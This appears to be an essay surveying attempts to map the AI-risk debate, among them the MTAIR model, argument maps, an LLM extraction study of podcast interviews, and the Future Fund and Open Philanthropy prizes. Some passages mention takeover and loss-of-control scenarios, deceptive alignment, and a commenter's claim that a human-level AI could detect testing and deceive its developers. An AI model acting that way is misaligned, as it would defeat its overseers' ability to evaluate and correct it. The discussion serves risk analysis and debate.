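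*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the team's summary report, describes a model made up of several modules. It starts with analogies, such as human evolution, and general beliefs about intelligence. Further modules cover the routes to high-level machine intelligence and how quickly it might then improve. Another covers mesa-optimization, in which training produces a system that pursues goals of its own, much as natural selection produced humans who want things other than offspring. The later parts cover whether safety research could prevent problems, and then types of failure, including a sudden takeover and a gradual loss of control.

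The modules affect each other. Whether the AI behaves like an agent affects whether it would try to redesign itself. Whether redesign is feasible affects how suddenly its abilities could grow, which affects the chance of catastrophe. The team built the model in Analytica, a commercial program for decision models. Readers could download a free version, but editing the full model required an expensive license, which must have discouraged outsiders from correcting it.

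The second half of the plan was to collect probabilities from experts and calculate the chance of each kind of failure. Users would be able to replace any expert's number with their own. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, from the same team, explains why this work could not start with a questionnaire. Experts disagree about what terms such as "mesa-optimizer" mean, and asking when high-level machine intelligence will arrive is of little use if each expert has a different machine in mind. The 2023 collaboration later had the same problem with its question about AI "displacing" humans.

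The team therefore adapted a method from anthropology called pile sorting. An expert receives cards with terms from AI safety, groups them in whatever way seems useful, and explains the choices to an interviewer. Comparing several experts' piles could show that they think about the subject differently, before anyone asks them for numerical estimates. The team had tried this on its own members but not yet on outside experts, and had found no way to summarize the results except in long written discussions.

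Choosing the experts was another difficulty. People who are not already worried about mesa-optimization may be unable to answer questions about it, so the answers would come mainly from people who are. The leading researchers, whose views the team most wanted, also had the least time. The team was also unsure whether experts are good at forecasting, or mainly at suggesting ideas for generalist forecasters to judge.

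The 2022 report describes software that can accept probabilities, which is a smaller achievement than a model filled with many experts' beliefs. To demonstrate it, the team used Carlsmith's argument as the "inside view", an estimate based on the details of the case. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* shows that the model combined this with an "outside view" based on more general comparisons. This proved that the software could run, but Carlsmith's argument already had a probability for every premise. The harder part of the plan was to find out what people who think differently from Carlsmith would put in place of his argument.

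Some newer models cover much less. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* divides AI-assisted cybercrime into scenarios and estimates how often attackers would try each one, how likely they would succeed, and how much harm would follow. One critic suspected that asking security experts directly for the total damage would be more accurate. Krys defended the method, replying that the team's workshops had favored narrower questions. Critics had the same argument with Carlsmith about splitting a claim into steps, but comparing both kinds of estimate with a year's actual losses could eventually settle this one.

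### Public maps

Specialists made MTAIR's maps for other specialists. The Society Library, a nonprofit founded by Jamie Joyce, maps public controversies for a general audience. According to the Foresight Institute's *Bridging to the Gap to the Security Field*, it extracts arguments, claims and evidence from many kinds of media and tries to include every point of view it can detect. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 076*, Joyce explains that the library links the claims so that they support larger propositions.

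Filmer (2023), in *Society Library seeking contributions for canonical AI Safety debate map*, reported that the library had begun work on AI safety and wanted experts to suggest papers, articles, group chats and positions to include. The library was also holding weekly evenings in San Francisco on using AI to help with the mapping. Because it collects what people have already published, its map can cover a wide range of views, including those of leading skeptics who never take part. But nobody has to answer an objection or say what would change their mind.

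Joyce would not count this as a failure. Joyce's *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* argues that maps are meant to lay out a debate for anyone who wants to understand it, not to make two strangers' opinions converge.

Users of Kialo, a public debate site, write the argument maps themselves. They add pros and cons beneath a claim and vote on how much each one matters. These votes reflect visitors' opinions, so they are a poor guide to how much an argument matters to the experts who disagree.

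AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has published simpler guides. One is *A mapping of claims about AI risk*, a spreadsheet that matches up claims that different writers have made in different words. Another is *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), which came with a poll for readers. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Ten arguments*, one reader who was concerned about AI said that none of the ten explained that concern very well, so even a careful list can miss people's actual reasons.

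Commenters also discussed how to word the poll. One option was to ask how many times more likely each argument makes a catastrophe seem, but the objection was that the arguments overlap. If two of them depend on AI having goals that conflict with human ones, a reader who has accepted the first has already accepted much of the second.

### Having language models draw the map

Much of the work of making a map is reading arguments and breaking them into claims. Valentin Meyer's 2025 thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, credits MTAIR in its preface with showing that formal models of AI risk are possible, "even if arduously manual". Meyer built a system that uses language models to do this work. It first turns a text into a hierarchy of claims, then adds probabilities to produce a Bayesian network. Meyer reports that it reduced weeks of work on arguments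 such as Carlsmith's to minutes, but calls the extraction imperfect and the validation preliminary. Carlsmith's argument is also unusually easy to convert because it already includes probabilities. When a writer gives no numbers, a language model has to guess them, and the result may not represent anyone's beliefs.

Koçak and colleagues avoided that problem by extracting reasons without probabilities. Their study, first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, uses interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models, Claude and DeepSeek, separately summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke it into conclusions and supporting premises. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their work and made the final decision. The process produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with about five premises each. For 76% of the conclusions,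 the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated.

The models sorted the premises into five types: current or past facts, forecasts, causes and effects, values, and definitions. On existential risk, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which produced 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82% of these as pairs of conclusions that no one could consistently hold together. They then searched for the premises on which each pair diverged.

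The table compares each premise type's share of the root disagreements with its share of the premises. The two shares would match if people disagreed about every type equally often.

| Type of premise, on existential risk | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

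About two-thirds of the root disagreements concern causes and forecasts, only a ninth concern values, and most of the rest concern definitions. Arguments about AI and jobs were similar, with even more disagreement about forecasts. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where people disputed what counts as a real relationship, but that sample was too small to be sure.

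The low figure for facts may have little to do with AI. Speakers often choose facts that they expect everyone to accept, such as Yampolskiy's premise that a perpetual motion machine is impossible, so facts would probably cause few disputes on any subject. The low figure for values is more informative. It is consistent with the 2023 collaboration, in which the participants argued mainly about how AI would develop and what it would do, and because the two methods are so different, their results are better evidence together than either is alone.

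However, the five types leave out one of the explanations from that collaboration, that the camps reason differently about the future. The researchers acknowledge that their scheme does not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good evidence. In another of their examples, the investor Marc Andreessen argues that warnings of AI catastrophe make no testable predictions and are therefore closer to religion than to science. The models record this as a set of facts, definitions and values, but his real dispute with someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky, the guest the researchers pair him with, is about whether to trust a theory that nobody can test yet.

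Unstated values are another weak point. The models can easily add the premise that extinction is bad, which both sides accept. They may be less likely to detect that two people, such as LeCun and Yampolskiy, disagree about how much risk is worth taking for AI's benefits. About 42% of the value premises in the study were unstated, so the result depends heavily on what the models infer.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments by hand, accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented. But they compared the arguments with summaries written by language models, and did not check the later step of finding disagreements. On existential risk, Claude and DeepSeek both found the conflict that GPT-4.1 finally chose in 74% of cases, and agreed on exactly where it was in only 60%. When they found the same conflict, they agreed on its type 85% of the time. These results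 are good enough to support the broad pattern, but single entries warrant caution.

The podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and most of the pairs never debated each other. A guest who heard the other's argument might have conceded a point or explained that they meant something else. Koçak and colleagues accept this and offer the method mainly to observers who want to understand the debate.

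Their combined map of existential risk contains 70 different causal stories. The most common pessimistic one, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for humans, appears in only 14 arguments, although 106 conclusions were pessimistic. The most common optimistic one, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, appears in ten. Each camp therefore seems to rely on many different arguments, so refuting the most popular one would leave most members' reasons intact. This may help explain why no single question in the 2023 collaboration accounted for more than about a tenth of the disagreement.

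People are still mapping the debate with other methods. In May 2026, nine participants in AI Safety Camp, a research program, published *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, 2026) as part of a project on the assumptions behind the debate.

### Has a map changed an expert's mind?

Cottier and Shah's 2019 diagram, MTAIR's elicitation plan and the podcast study give no evidence that a map has changed experts' probabilities, because none of them included a measurement of those probabilities before and after experts studied a map. The reader who tried to rebuild the 2019 diagram in 2021 came close to a test. They planned to enter probabilities and let the calculation determine their beliefs, but stopped before assigning any numbers because they felt uneasy about reworking an old diagram without first talking to the people who made it.

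Studies of whether mapping improves students' reasoning are weak evidence about whether it would settle this dispute, because the experts mostly already have the skills it teaches students, such as identifying premises. By the end of the 2023 collaboration, each camp could list most of the other's main arguments, which is much of what a map would have taught them, but their forecasts had barely moved. This is only indirect evidence, because a map also shows how claims are linked, and few people can work out in their heads how a dozen linked claims affect an overall forecast. But it suggests that seeing the other side's reasons laid out clearly would not be enough to bring the camps together.

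A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask experts from both camps for their probabilities, then randomly assign half to study a map and half to read the same arguments as an essay. Asking for the probabilities again afterward and a few months later would show whether the map changed forecasts more than the essay did. The researchers could also ask each expert to identify the claim on which they and a named opponent differ most, since a map might help experts find that claim even if no forecast changed.

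The mapmakers wanted to clarify the debate, so they had little reason to record what readers believed at the start. Maintaining a map also takes time that could go into testing it, and an unmaintained map soon lacks the arguments experts care about most. Automatic extraction could reduce the maintenance work, and it might also help with mistakes in the evidence. In the discussion of *Epistemic maps for AI debates or for other issues*, one participant described a study with an apparently flawed experiment that 50 to 100 later papers had cited. A map that recorded which claims relied on the study could flag all of them for review.

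Language models cannot easily replace the experts. Only LeCun can say whether he would give up his conclusion if progress turned out to be sudden, and he has little reason to spend an afternoon correcting a stranger's diagram of his views. The 2022 tournament and the 2023 collaboration paid people to explain their reasoning, while MTAIR relied largely on comments from volunteers.

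## Two prizes for changing a funder's mind

The people making argument maps could offer experts little incentive to explain what would change their minds. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI risk. Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest the following year. Both funders were giving large sums to work on AI risk, so a mistake about that risk would be expensive. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) thought it "really possible" that the whole subject was "a misguided sideshow", and wanted to find out before allocating hundreds of millions of dollars.

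### The Future Fund's offer

Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, published his own probabilities for three statements about AGI. He described them as fair betting odds, not the output of a model. AGI meant AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that transformed the world as much as such AI would. A catastrophe meant people lost control of AGI and humanity went extinct or lost most of its future potential.

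| Statement | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

Entrants had three months. The fund promised at least six prizes even if nobody reached a threshold, with $50,000 each for the three most informative entries and $15,000 each for the next few. It also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions, and the same for a new standard critique of its position.

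Entrants could reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit it had been a mistake. The fund therefore added a second jury of superforecasters, chosen by Good Judgment, whom Beckstead and colleagues saw as an impartial lay jury. They would read a selection of popular or nominated entries and could award $200,000 or more to someone the fund had wrongly denied a large prize. This was only a partial safeguard, because an argument that convinced the jury but not the fund might earn $200,000 instead of the $1.5 million it would have earned if the fund had agreed.

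### What the money rewarded

The next table shows the prize an essay could win by moving the fund's probability of catastrophe away from 15%. The third column uses the 2023 collaboration's measure of information, *D*(*q*, *p*), where *p* is 15% and *q* is the fund's new probability.

| New probability | Change in the odds | Information (bits) | Prize for the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 3% | divided by 5.7 | 0.12 | $1.5 million |
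| 7% | divided by 2.3 | 0.044 | $500,000 |
| 8% | divided by 2.0 | 0.032 | none |
| 15% | none | 0 | none |
| 20% | multiplied by 1.4 | 0.013 | none |
| 35% | multiplied by 3.1 | 0.18 | $500,000 |
| Just above 75% | multiplied by 17 | 1.30 | $1.5 million |

An essay that lowered the fund's estimate to 8% might win one of the $50,000 prizes, while one that lowered it to 7% would win $500,000. This gave entrants a reason to exaggerate. Someone who believed the right figure was 10% might win $50,000 by persuading the fund of it. If they argued for 2% instead, and had a one-in-five chance of bringing the estimate down to 7%, they would win $100,000 on average. A commenter, Jay Bailey, noticed this incentive and planned to write down the fund's questions and answer them before looking at the thresholds.

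The payoffs also favored skeptics. Raising the estimate enough to win $1.5 million required evidence three times as strong as lowering it enough to win the same amount, and 11 times as much information. The fund probably didn't intend this imbalance, which arises because 15% is much closer to zero than to 100%, even though the thresholds look roughly balanced in percentage points.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere proposed paying a fixed amount per bit of information instead. Under the fund's rules, two essays might each move it halfway to a threshold and neither would clearly deserve the prize. An entrant with evidence on both sides would do best to leave half of it out. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that small shifts really are worth very little to a funder. Suppose a funder divides its budget between preparing for early and late AGI in proportion to their probabilities. Moving from 50% to 51%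 redirects 1% of the budget, and each redirected dollar does only slightly more good than before. Moving from 50% to 60% redirects ten times as much money and improves each dollar's use by about ten times as much, so it is worth roughly a hundred times more. (The information measure gives the same answer, 0.029 bits compared with 0.00029.)

Cotton-Barratt's point justifies paying much more for large shifts, but not a sudden jump in the prize between 8% and 7%. Sempere also distinguished what a funder values from what it should reward, because entrants can game a payment for changed minds more easily than a payment for information.

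An argument that the fund was already right could earn at most $200,000, and only if it was a new standard reference. A commenter pointed out that such an argument could still be useful, because a funder with more confidence in its estimate would expect to learn less by waiting and might spend its money sooner. Beckstead agreed that this was reasonable, but thought a prize for confirmation would be hard to explain simply, and that seeing the best opposing arguments would serve the same purpose.

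### Why entrants expected it to fail

Beckstead invited readers to predict why the prize might fail to change the fund's mind. The most popular answer came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka had started to write a case for higher risk but got stuck because he thought Beckstead had probably read the same arguments and still disagreed, for a reason Habryka didn't know. Beckstead replied that he found Carlsmith's premises broadly reasonable and would probably revise his view if someone showed that the probabilities assigned to them should be very different.

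The blogger nostalgebraist wanted to know why earlier criticism had failed. Open Philanthropy had commissioned expert reviews of several reports the Future Fund relied on, and some reviewers disagreed strongly. One economist put the chance of explosive economic growth at "Like 0% low". A new critic could not tell what would work without knowing why such reviews had changed so little. Tom Davidson, who wrote two of the reports, answered that he had published a response to each review and that the reviews were more favorable than the quotations suggested. That may be true, but a specialist deciding whether to spend a month on an essay would still have had to read many reports and replies to find an argument that might persuade the fund.

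Others thought the questions were too narrow. Michael Dickens argued that it would be very hard to persuade the fund to cut its risk estimate from 15% to 1.5%, but might be much easier to persuade it that solving alignment would cost ten times more than it thought. Either change would make a dollar spent on AI safety look a tenth as useful, but only the first could win a large prize. In its announcement, the fund had also raised the possibility that it should be "focusing on entirely different aspects of the problem", but no large prize covered arguments for that. Beckstead said the fund had chosen something it could communicate and judge cleanly.

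Critics questioned who would enter and whether all entries would get a fair reading. Linch, a forum commenter, thought that three months suited people who already had a counterargument, and that finding a new one would take six months or a year. Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, warned that the jargon would put off outsiders. The fund did not promise to read every entry and planned to rely partly on which ones attracted attention. Another commenter noted that about half the winners of a recent Open Philanthropy contest had attracted almost no attention. The superforecasters would also see only popular or nominated entries, so an unpopular argument might never reach them or the fund.

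FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, seven weeks after the announcement and six weeks before the deadline. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. The experiment ended before anyone could learn whether that much money would produce better arguments.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy (2023) announced a contest that kept two of the Future Fund's questions, on AGI by 2043 and on catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. It accepted anything published since the Future Fund announced its prize, so that people could still enter work they had begun for that prize. The new prizes were much smaller and did not depend on thresholds. Two essays would win $50,000 each, two $37,500 and two $25,000, for a total of $225,000.

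The judges were Open Philanthropy employees and contractors, and the funder kept their names secret so that entrants would not write for one person's beliefs. It did publish the range of their probabilities. Their estimates for AGI by 2043 ran from about 10% to about 45%, the same two values at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000. Their estimates for catastrophe ran from about 5% to about 50%, a wider range than the Future Fund's thresholds of 7% and 35%. So colleagues at one foundation, with access to the same research and each other's reasons, disagreed by more than the shift for which the Future Fund had offered the prize. Entrants also could not know whether a higher or a lower probability would challenge the judges, since a good argument for 20% would raise one judge's estimate and lower another's. This removed much of the reward for exaggeration, but it made Habryka's problem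 worse, because entrants had even less idea what the judges found doubtful.

Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023), judges gave each essay up to ten points for changing their beliefs, weighted at 67%, and up to ten for clarifying the concepts involved, weighted at 33%. An essay that scored 4 for changing beliefs and 10 for clarity would receive 5.98, beating one that scored 6 and 5, which would receive 5.67. This scoring is sensible if a funder wants to know what to investigate next, but it means that a winning essay need not have changed anyone's beliefs much.

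David Thorstad, the most skeptical of Carlsmith's reviewers, asked for a broader panel of judges. He argued that a philanthropic prize meant to advance understanding would normally have one or two judges from the foundation and leading specialists as the rest, and that like-minded groups tend to reinforce their own views. An organizer replied that Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges, but that the prize was meant to update its own thinking and outsiders would have found it harder to represent its point of view. The organizer shared the worry about groupthink and mentioned an adversarial collaboration already under way, evidently the eight-week project with skeptics.

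Both were right about different aims. Only the grantmaker can report whether an argument changed its mind, but it is a poor judge of whether its mind should have changed. A contest could have used both the grantmaker and an outside jury as judges and published where they disagreed. The Future Fund's two juries would have come close to this if the fund had survived.

### Six skeptical winners

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries, which works out to $1,667 in prize money per entry. That is low pay for weeks of original research, unless the writer wanted to do it anyway. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft 2023) lists six winners, all of whom leaned toward lower estimates of risk or later dates for AGI. The first prizes went to an essay on interest rates and Quintin Pope's essay on evolution. David Wheaton won a second prize for arguing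 that deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals during training, is less than 1% likely by default. Zach Freitas-Groff won the other second prize for estimating the risk of catastrophe by comparison with past events. The third prizes went to Michael Cohen, for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and Alex Bates, for replacing single-number estimates with ranges.

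Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its write-up of the 2022 tournament, more than any essay won. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. This is a little surprising, since the tournament mainly showed what skilled forecasters believed, while most essays tried to give reasons. Evidently the funder found so many unpersuaded forecasters harder to dismiss than any single argument. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, but it had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later work.

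When a reader asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft answered that the organization had no single view, and that the winning entries had not collectively moved even the judges' views "a ton". He added that the contest was meant to find the best challenges to the funder's worldview, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more skeptical than the funder. The winners' skepticism is therefore weak evidence about which side has better arguments, because an essay defending the judges' average estimate would have had little chance of changing it.

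Another reader asked which judges had changed their estimates and why, or, if none had, what the contest had taught its organizers. The thread contains no answer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that nobody could make good use of the results because Open Philanthropy had not said which of the winners' claims the judges liked and which they rejected. There seems to be no public record of a winning essay changing a grant or a probability. The 2022 tournament did better, since it partly inspired the funder's call for new AI benchmarks.

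So the missing information may matter as much as the small reported effect. Each judge could have taken a few minutes to write down a probability before reading the finalists and again after each one. Publishing those probabilities would have let readers see whether "not a ton" meant that eight judges moved by one percentage point or one judge moved by ten.

### The argument from interest rates

The first of the two top essays asks what investors expect. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish start from the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in 30 years have little reason to save for then, and people who expect to be dead have none. If investors expected either, they would lend less, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates. A standard formula expresses this as

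*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, including their chance of dying, *g* is economic growth, and *σ* is how strongly they prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%. At the end of 2022, the US government's 30-year real rate was 1.6%.

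To account for uncertainty about whether transformative AI is coming, Chow and colleagues used a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy that amounts to about a 63% chance of such AI within 30 years. A bond that pays out in 30 years would then be useful to its owner in only 37% of cases, because in the rest the owner would be dead or so rich that the payout wouldn't matter. To compensate, the bond would have to pay about 3.4 percentage points more a year. The essay's fuller model, which also uses Beckstead's 15% estimate of catastrophe, gives an increase of 3.1 points, from 2.8% to 5.9%. With Beckstead's 20% chance of AGI by 2043, the increase would be 1.1 points.

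Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or investors are badly wrong and anyone who knows better can profit. A philanthropist who expects transformative AI soon should therefore borrow cheaply and spend the money now. This is an unusually practical challenge to such a funder, who would have to change either their beliefs or their finances.

But the essay has almost no bearing on the dispute between the concerned and the skeptics. In its model, raising the chance that AI is misaligned from 0% to 100% increases the interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because the prospects of wealth and extinction both discourage saving. Even a perfect market forecast of this kind would show when investors expect AI to transform the world, but not whether they expect to survive it.

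Some readers thought the conclusion was obvious. Daniel Eth, who helped lead the MTAIR mapping project, pointed out that hardly any market analysts discussed AGI in 2022. Matthew Barnett thought it was still worth testing an obvious belief against a precise prediction. Ted Sanders, a skeptic in the 2023 collaboration, defended the essay, arguing that investors have strong financial reasons to be right. But if an investor expects AI to make money nearly worthless, they profit from betting on higher interest rates only if many others come to agree while money still matters. Chow and colleagues acknowledged this problem but answered that it arises only if powerful AI arrives very suddenly and markets are slow to notice. They also suggested borrowing to spend now, which avoids the problem for an individual, but one person's borrowing barely affects the world's interest rates.

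The most damaging objection is that expecting transformative AI might lower interest rates. Barnett suggested in 2023 that people might save more if they hoped to live longer or feared being left behind by richer investors. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" is not one thing, which makes its effect on rates harder to predict. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reported a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. One intuitive reason is that people who expect AI to replace them at work would want savings to live on. Rates rose in Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), so the direction seems to depend on details that economists have not settled.

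The market evidence since the contest does not fit the essay's theory well either. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US bonds, including inflation-adjusted ones, fell around these releases and stayed lower for weeks. They fell mostly around releases that shifted a crowdsourced forecast toward faster AI progress, whereas the essay's reasoning implies they should have risen.

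If the formula is right, investors became less hopeful about growth when AI improved faster than expected. That seems strange, and Kung and Paron question that reading in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Andrews and Farboodi think investors may be taking transformative AI seriously, in which case low rates would be poor evidence of the opposite. Halperin still has a puzzle to explain. In March 2026 he discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

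Company valuations may be better evidence of what investors expect from successful AI. Sanders argued in his entry that a 10% chance of capturing 10% of the value from doubling the world economy for ten years would be worth about $10 trillion, far more than AI developers were worth or were spending in 2023. By April 2026, according to Dwarkesh Patel's *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, OpenAI alone had raised money at a valuation of $852 billion. That is less than a tenth of Sanders's figure, but it suggests that investors are not indifferent to AI's potential. Stock prices cannot show whether investors fear extinction, however, because shares are worthless if everyone dies.

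### The argument from evolution

Pope's essay is more directly about the danger. Pope responds to Nate Soares's argument that AI may take a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly spread to many new areas but its good behavior does not. The usual analogy is human evolution. Our ancestors' abilities grew slowly for millions of years, then humans quickly came to dominate the planet, and they now use contraception even though natural selection had favored having offspring.

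Pope attributes the jump in human abilities to a peculiarity of evolution. Natural selection acts on genes, but people learn most skills during life, and for most of prehistory nearly all of that learning disappeared at death. Once people could pass large amounts of knowledge to the next generation, it began to accumulate, and their abilities grew much faster than their genes changed. AI developers can already keep what a system learns, because training adjusts the system itself. In Pope's view, AI has therefore already received the one-time gain that caused the human jump. Pope also considers two other ways AI might improve suddenly, and argues that people could control both.

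A commenter, Max H, replied that the shape of the curve is not the main point. Max H argued that a system at human level can think about its own training, recognize that people are testing it and deceive them. A small step at that level might be enough if the system picked up a few key insights from papers on psychology and computer security. In 2023 no system was "anywhere near human-level in the relevant sense", Max H wrote, so the smooth behavior of existing systems could not show what would happen later. Pope answered that the second half of the essay deals with systems at or above human level. Max H thought the second half simply assumed that methods for controlling weaker systems would keep working.

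The years since offer mild evidence for Pope's view that the human jump was a special case. AI has improved very quickly, but through dozens of releases rather than one leap. The gains have stayed spread out even as developers have come to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Patel noted in April 2026 that some people had expected this change to slow progress, because longer tasks give less frequent feedback, but that progress seemed fast anyway.

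Max H's objection has become easier to test, because AI now matches top human performers at some tasks, such as olympiad mathematics. But steady gains in ability are not evidence that AI's behavior is improving as quickly. Someone who found the danger plausible in 2023 could accept everything Pope wrote about evolution and keep the same estimate, as long as the analogy was only one of their reasons. This may be why an essay could win first prize while barely changing its judges' views.

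### Prizes for open questions

Patel's prize, announced in the same April 2026 post, offered $20,000 for answers of no more than 1,000 words to one of four questions, including how AI companies will make money and what a foundation with $180 billion should do to make AI go well. Entrants did not have to shift anyone's probability estimates. Patel said the aim was to find a research collaborator, because résumés would not show who could reason well about unfamiliar subjects. He chose questions that language models had not answered to his satisfaction.

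More than 600 people entered, over four times as many as in Open Philanthropy's contest, though the prize money was less than a tenth as much. The shorter format surely helped, as did the prospect of a job and of reaching Patel's audience. Entrants also didn't need to guess why a funder had rejected earlier arguments, and someone who agreed with Patel about everything could still win by working out a better plan.

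Nobody can measure whether an answer to an open question changed a belief. Patel gave reasons for his choices, such as the originality of an analogy or how likely a proposal was to work, but they concern only the quality of the essays. The prize can succeed for him if he hires someone good, even if every winning essay turns out to be wrong.

Open questions may also suit a funder better because they allow answers that don't depend on settling how likely a catastrophe is. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher, won first prize with a plan to spend $40 billion to $60 billion over ten years on stopping diseases from spreading through the air, partly with germ-killing lamps that are safe for people. She argued that the plan would pay for itself by preventing ordinary illness and would also protect against an engineered pandemic. A foundation could accept it without first deciding whether the chance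 of catastrophe is 2% or 20%. Her essay would not have qualified for any of the large prizes under the Future Fund's rules.

A later competition on funding for effective altruism gave entrants more of the feedback that Mowshowitz had wanted from Open Philanthropy. In *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, a judge wrote that one essay, on the coming wealth of Anthropic's employees, got many of the main considerations right. The judge also listed points they would have framed differently and reported seeing the essay come up in many discussions since.

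## Prizes for persuasive arguments, and tests of what persuades

Before the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy offered prizes for changing their own minds, a smaller contest paid for arguments to persuade other people. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran the AI Safety Arguments Competition with colleagues in the spring of 2022. It offered $20,000 for short arguments that AI risk is real and important, and no prizes for arguments against that view.

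### Twenty-five words or fewer

Entrants wrote for policymakers, technology executives or machine learning researchers. They could submit paragraphs or "one-liners" of at most 25 words, and reuse someone else's argument if they credited the source. The organizers planned to divide the money among roughly 20 to 40 entries, or $500 to $1,000 each on average. They would judge how effective and soundly reasoned each argument was, and they ruled out misleading ones.

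The announcement drew more than 500 comments, many of them entries. One entrant wrote nearly the same paragraph twice. The first compared AI to corporations, which give shareholders what they ask for and do a lot of damage along the way. The second replaced corporations with governments and shareholders with voters, presumably to persuade readers who distrust the state as well as those who distrust big business.

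The organizers intended to test the arguments on each audience, publish a collection of the best and use them in summaries for outreach. That August, the Center for AI Safety offered another $20,000, this time for longer public materials. The Future Fund, which announced its own prize a month later, provided the money.

### The case against paying for one side

The organizers posted the contest on LessWrong, where one reader objected that it rewarded arguments for being convincing rather than true, paid for only one side, and asked for one-liners. The reader accepted that the contest might still be worth running.

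A convincing argument is weaker evidence if it won a one-sided contest. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical argument for AI risk has a 5% chance of sounding convincing if AI is dangerous and a 3% chance if it isn't. Someone who comes across one such argument and finds it convincing should multiply their odds that AI is dangerous by five-thirds. But if the argument is the best of 500, they should barely change their odds, because 500 attempts are nearly certain to produce a convincing one either way. A politician who reads the winning argument in a briefing won't know it was chosen from 500.

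A reader who can check an argument's reasoning doesn't need to care how it was selected. But the reasoning in a 25-word entry is hard to check, and the ban on misleading entries could remove false statements without supplying the missing counterarguments. Another critic worried that people persuaded by an argument that would have worked equally well if it were false might not be much use as safety researchers.

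Defenders answered that the danger was urgent, that careful reasoning had failed to persuade politicians, and that LessWrong's readers knew the arguments better than almost anyone. One defender pointed out that persuasion is easy to grade, because the organizers could ask people how seriously they took AI risk before and after reading an entry.

Two suggestions would have kept most of the benefits. One was to reward the best arguments on both sides. Skeptics might even find the case for concern more convincing if they could see that the organizers had also paid for opposing arguments, and could see the arguments they received. The other was to grade entries by whether readers could afterward answer questions the way a concerned person would. This would reward entries that explained the view well, even if readers still rejected it.

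LessWrong's moderators left the announcement on the site but took it off the front page, which they reserve for posts that explain rather than persuade. The original critic thought this was about right, reasoning that a little disapproval would discourage people from running such contests lightly.

### What machine learning researchers made of the arguments

Later that year, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) tested longer materials on machine learning researchers, one of the contest's three audiences. About 28 researchers, randomly selected from authors at leading machine learning conferences, spent about three and a half hours going through eight introductions to AI safety. They rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

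Essays by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first, and a talk by Joseph Carlsmith on his argument about power-seeking AI came last. The researchers said they wanted empirical evidence and to hear from people in their own field. Many disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear.

Chance could easily explain why Steinhardt's essays, which averaged 5.7 for how much people liked them, ranked above the runner-up, a talk by Gates that averaged 5.4. The ratings may also have been affected by the order of the materials, which was the same for everyone, and by knowing who had made them. More importantly, Gates and Burns did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. A commenter noticed that the favorites had less about existential risk than the two least popular pieces, so the researchers may have preferred them because there was less in them to accept. Another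 objected to the assumption that the arguments were correct and only needed better presentation.

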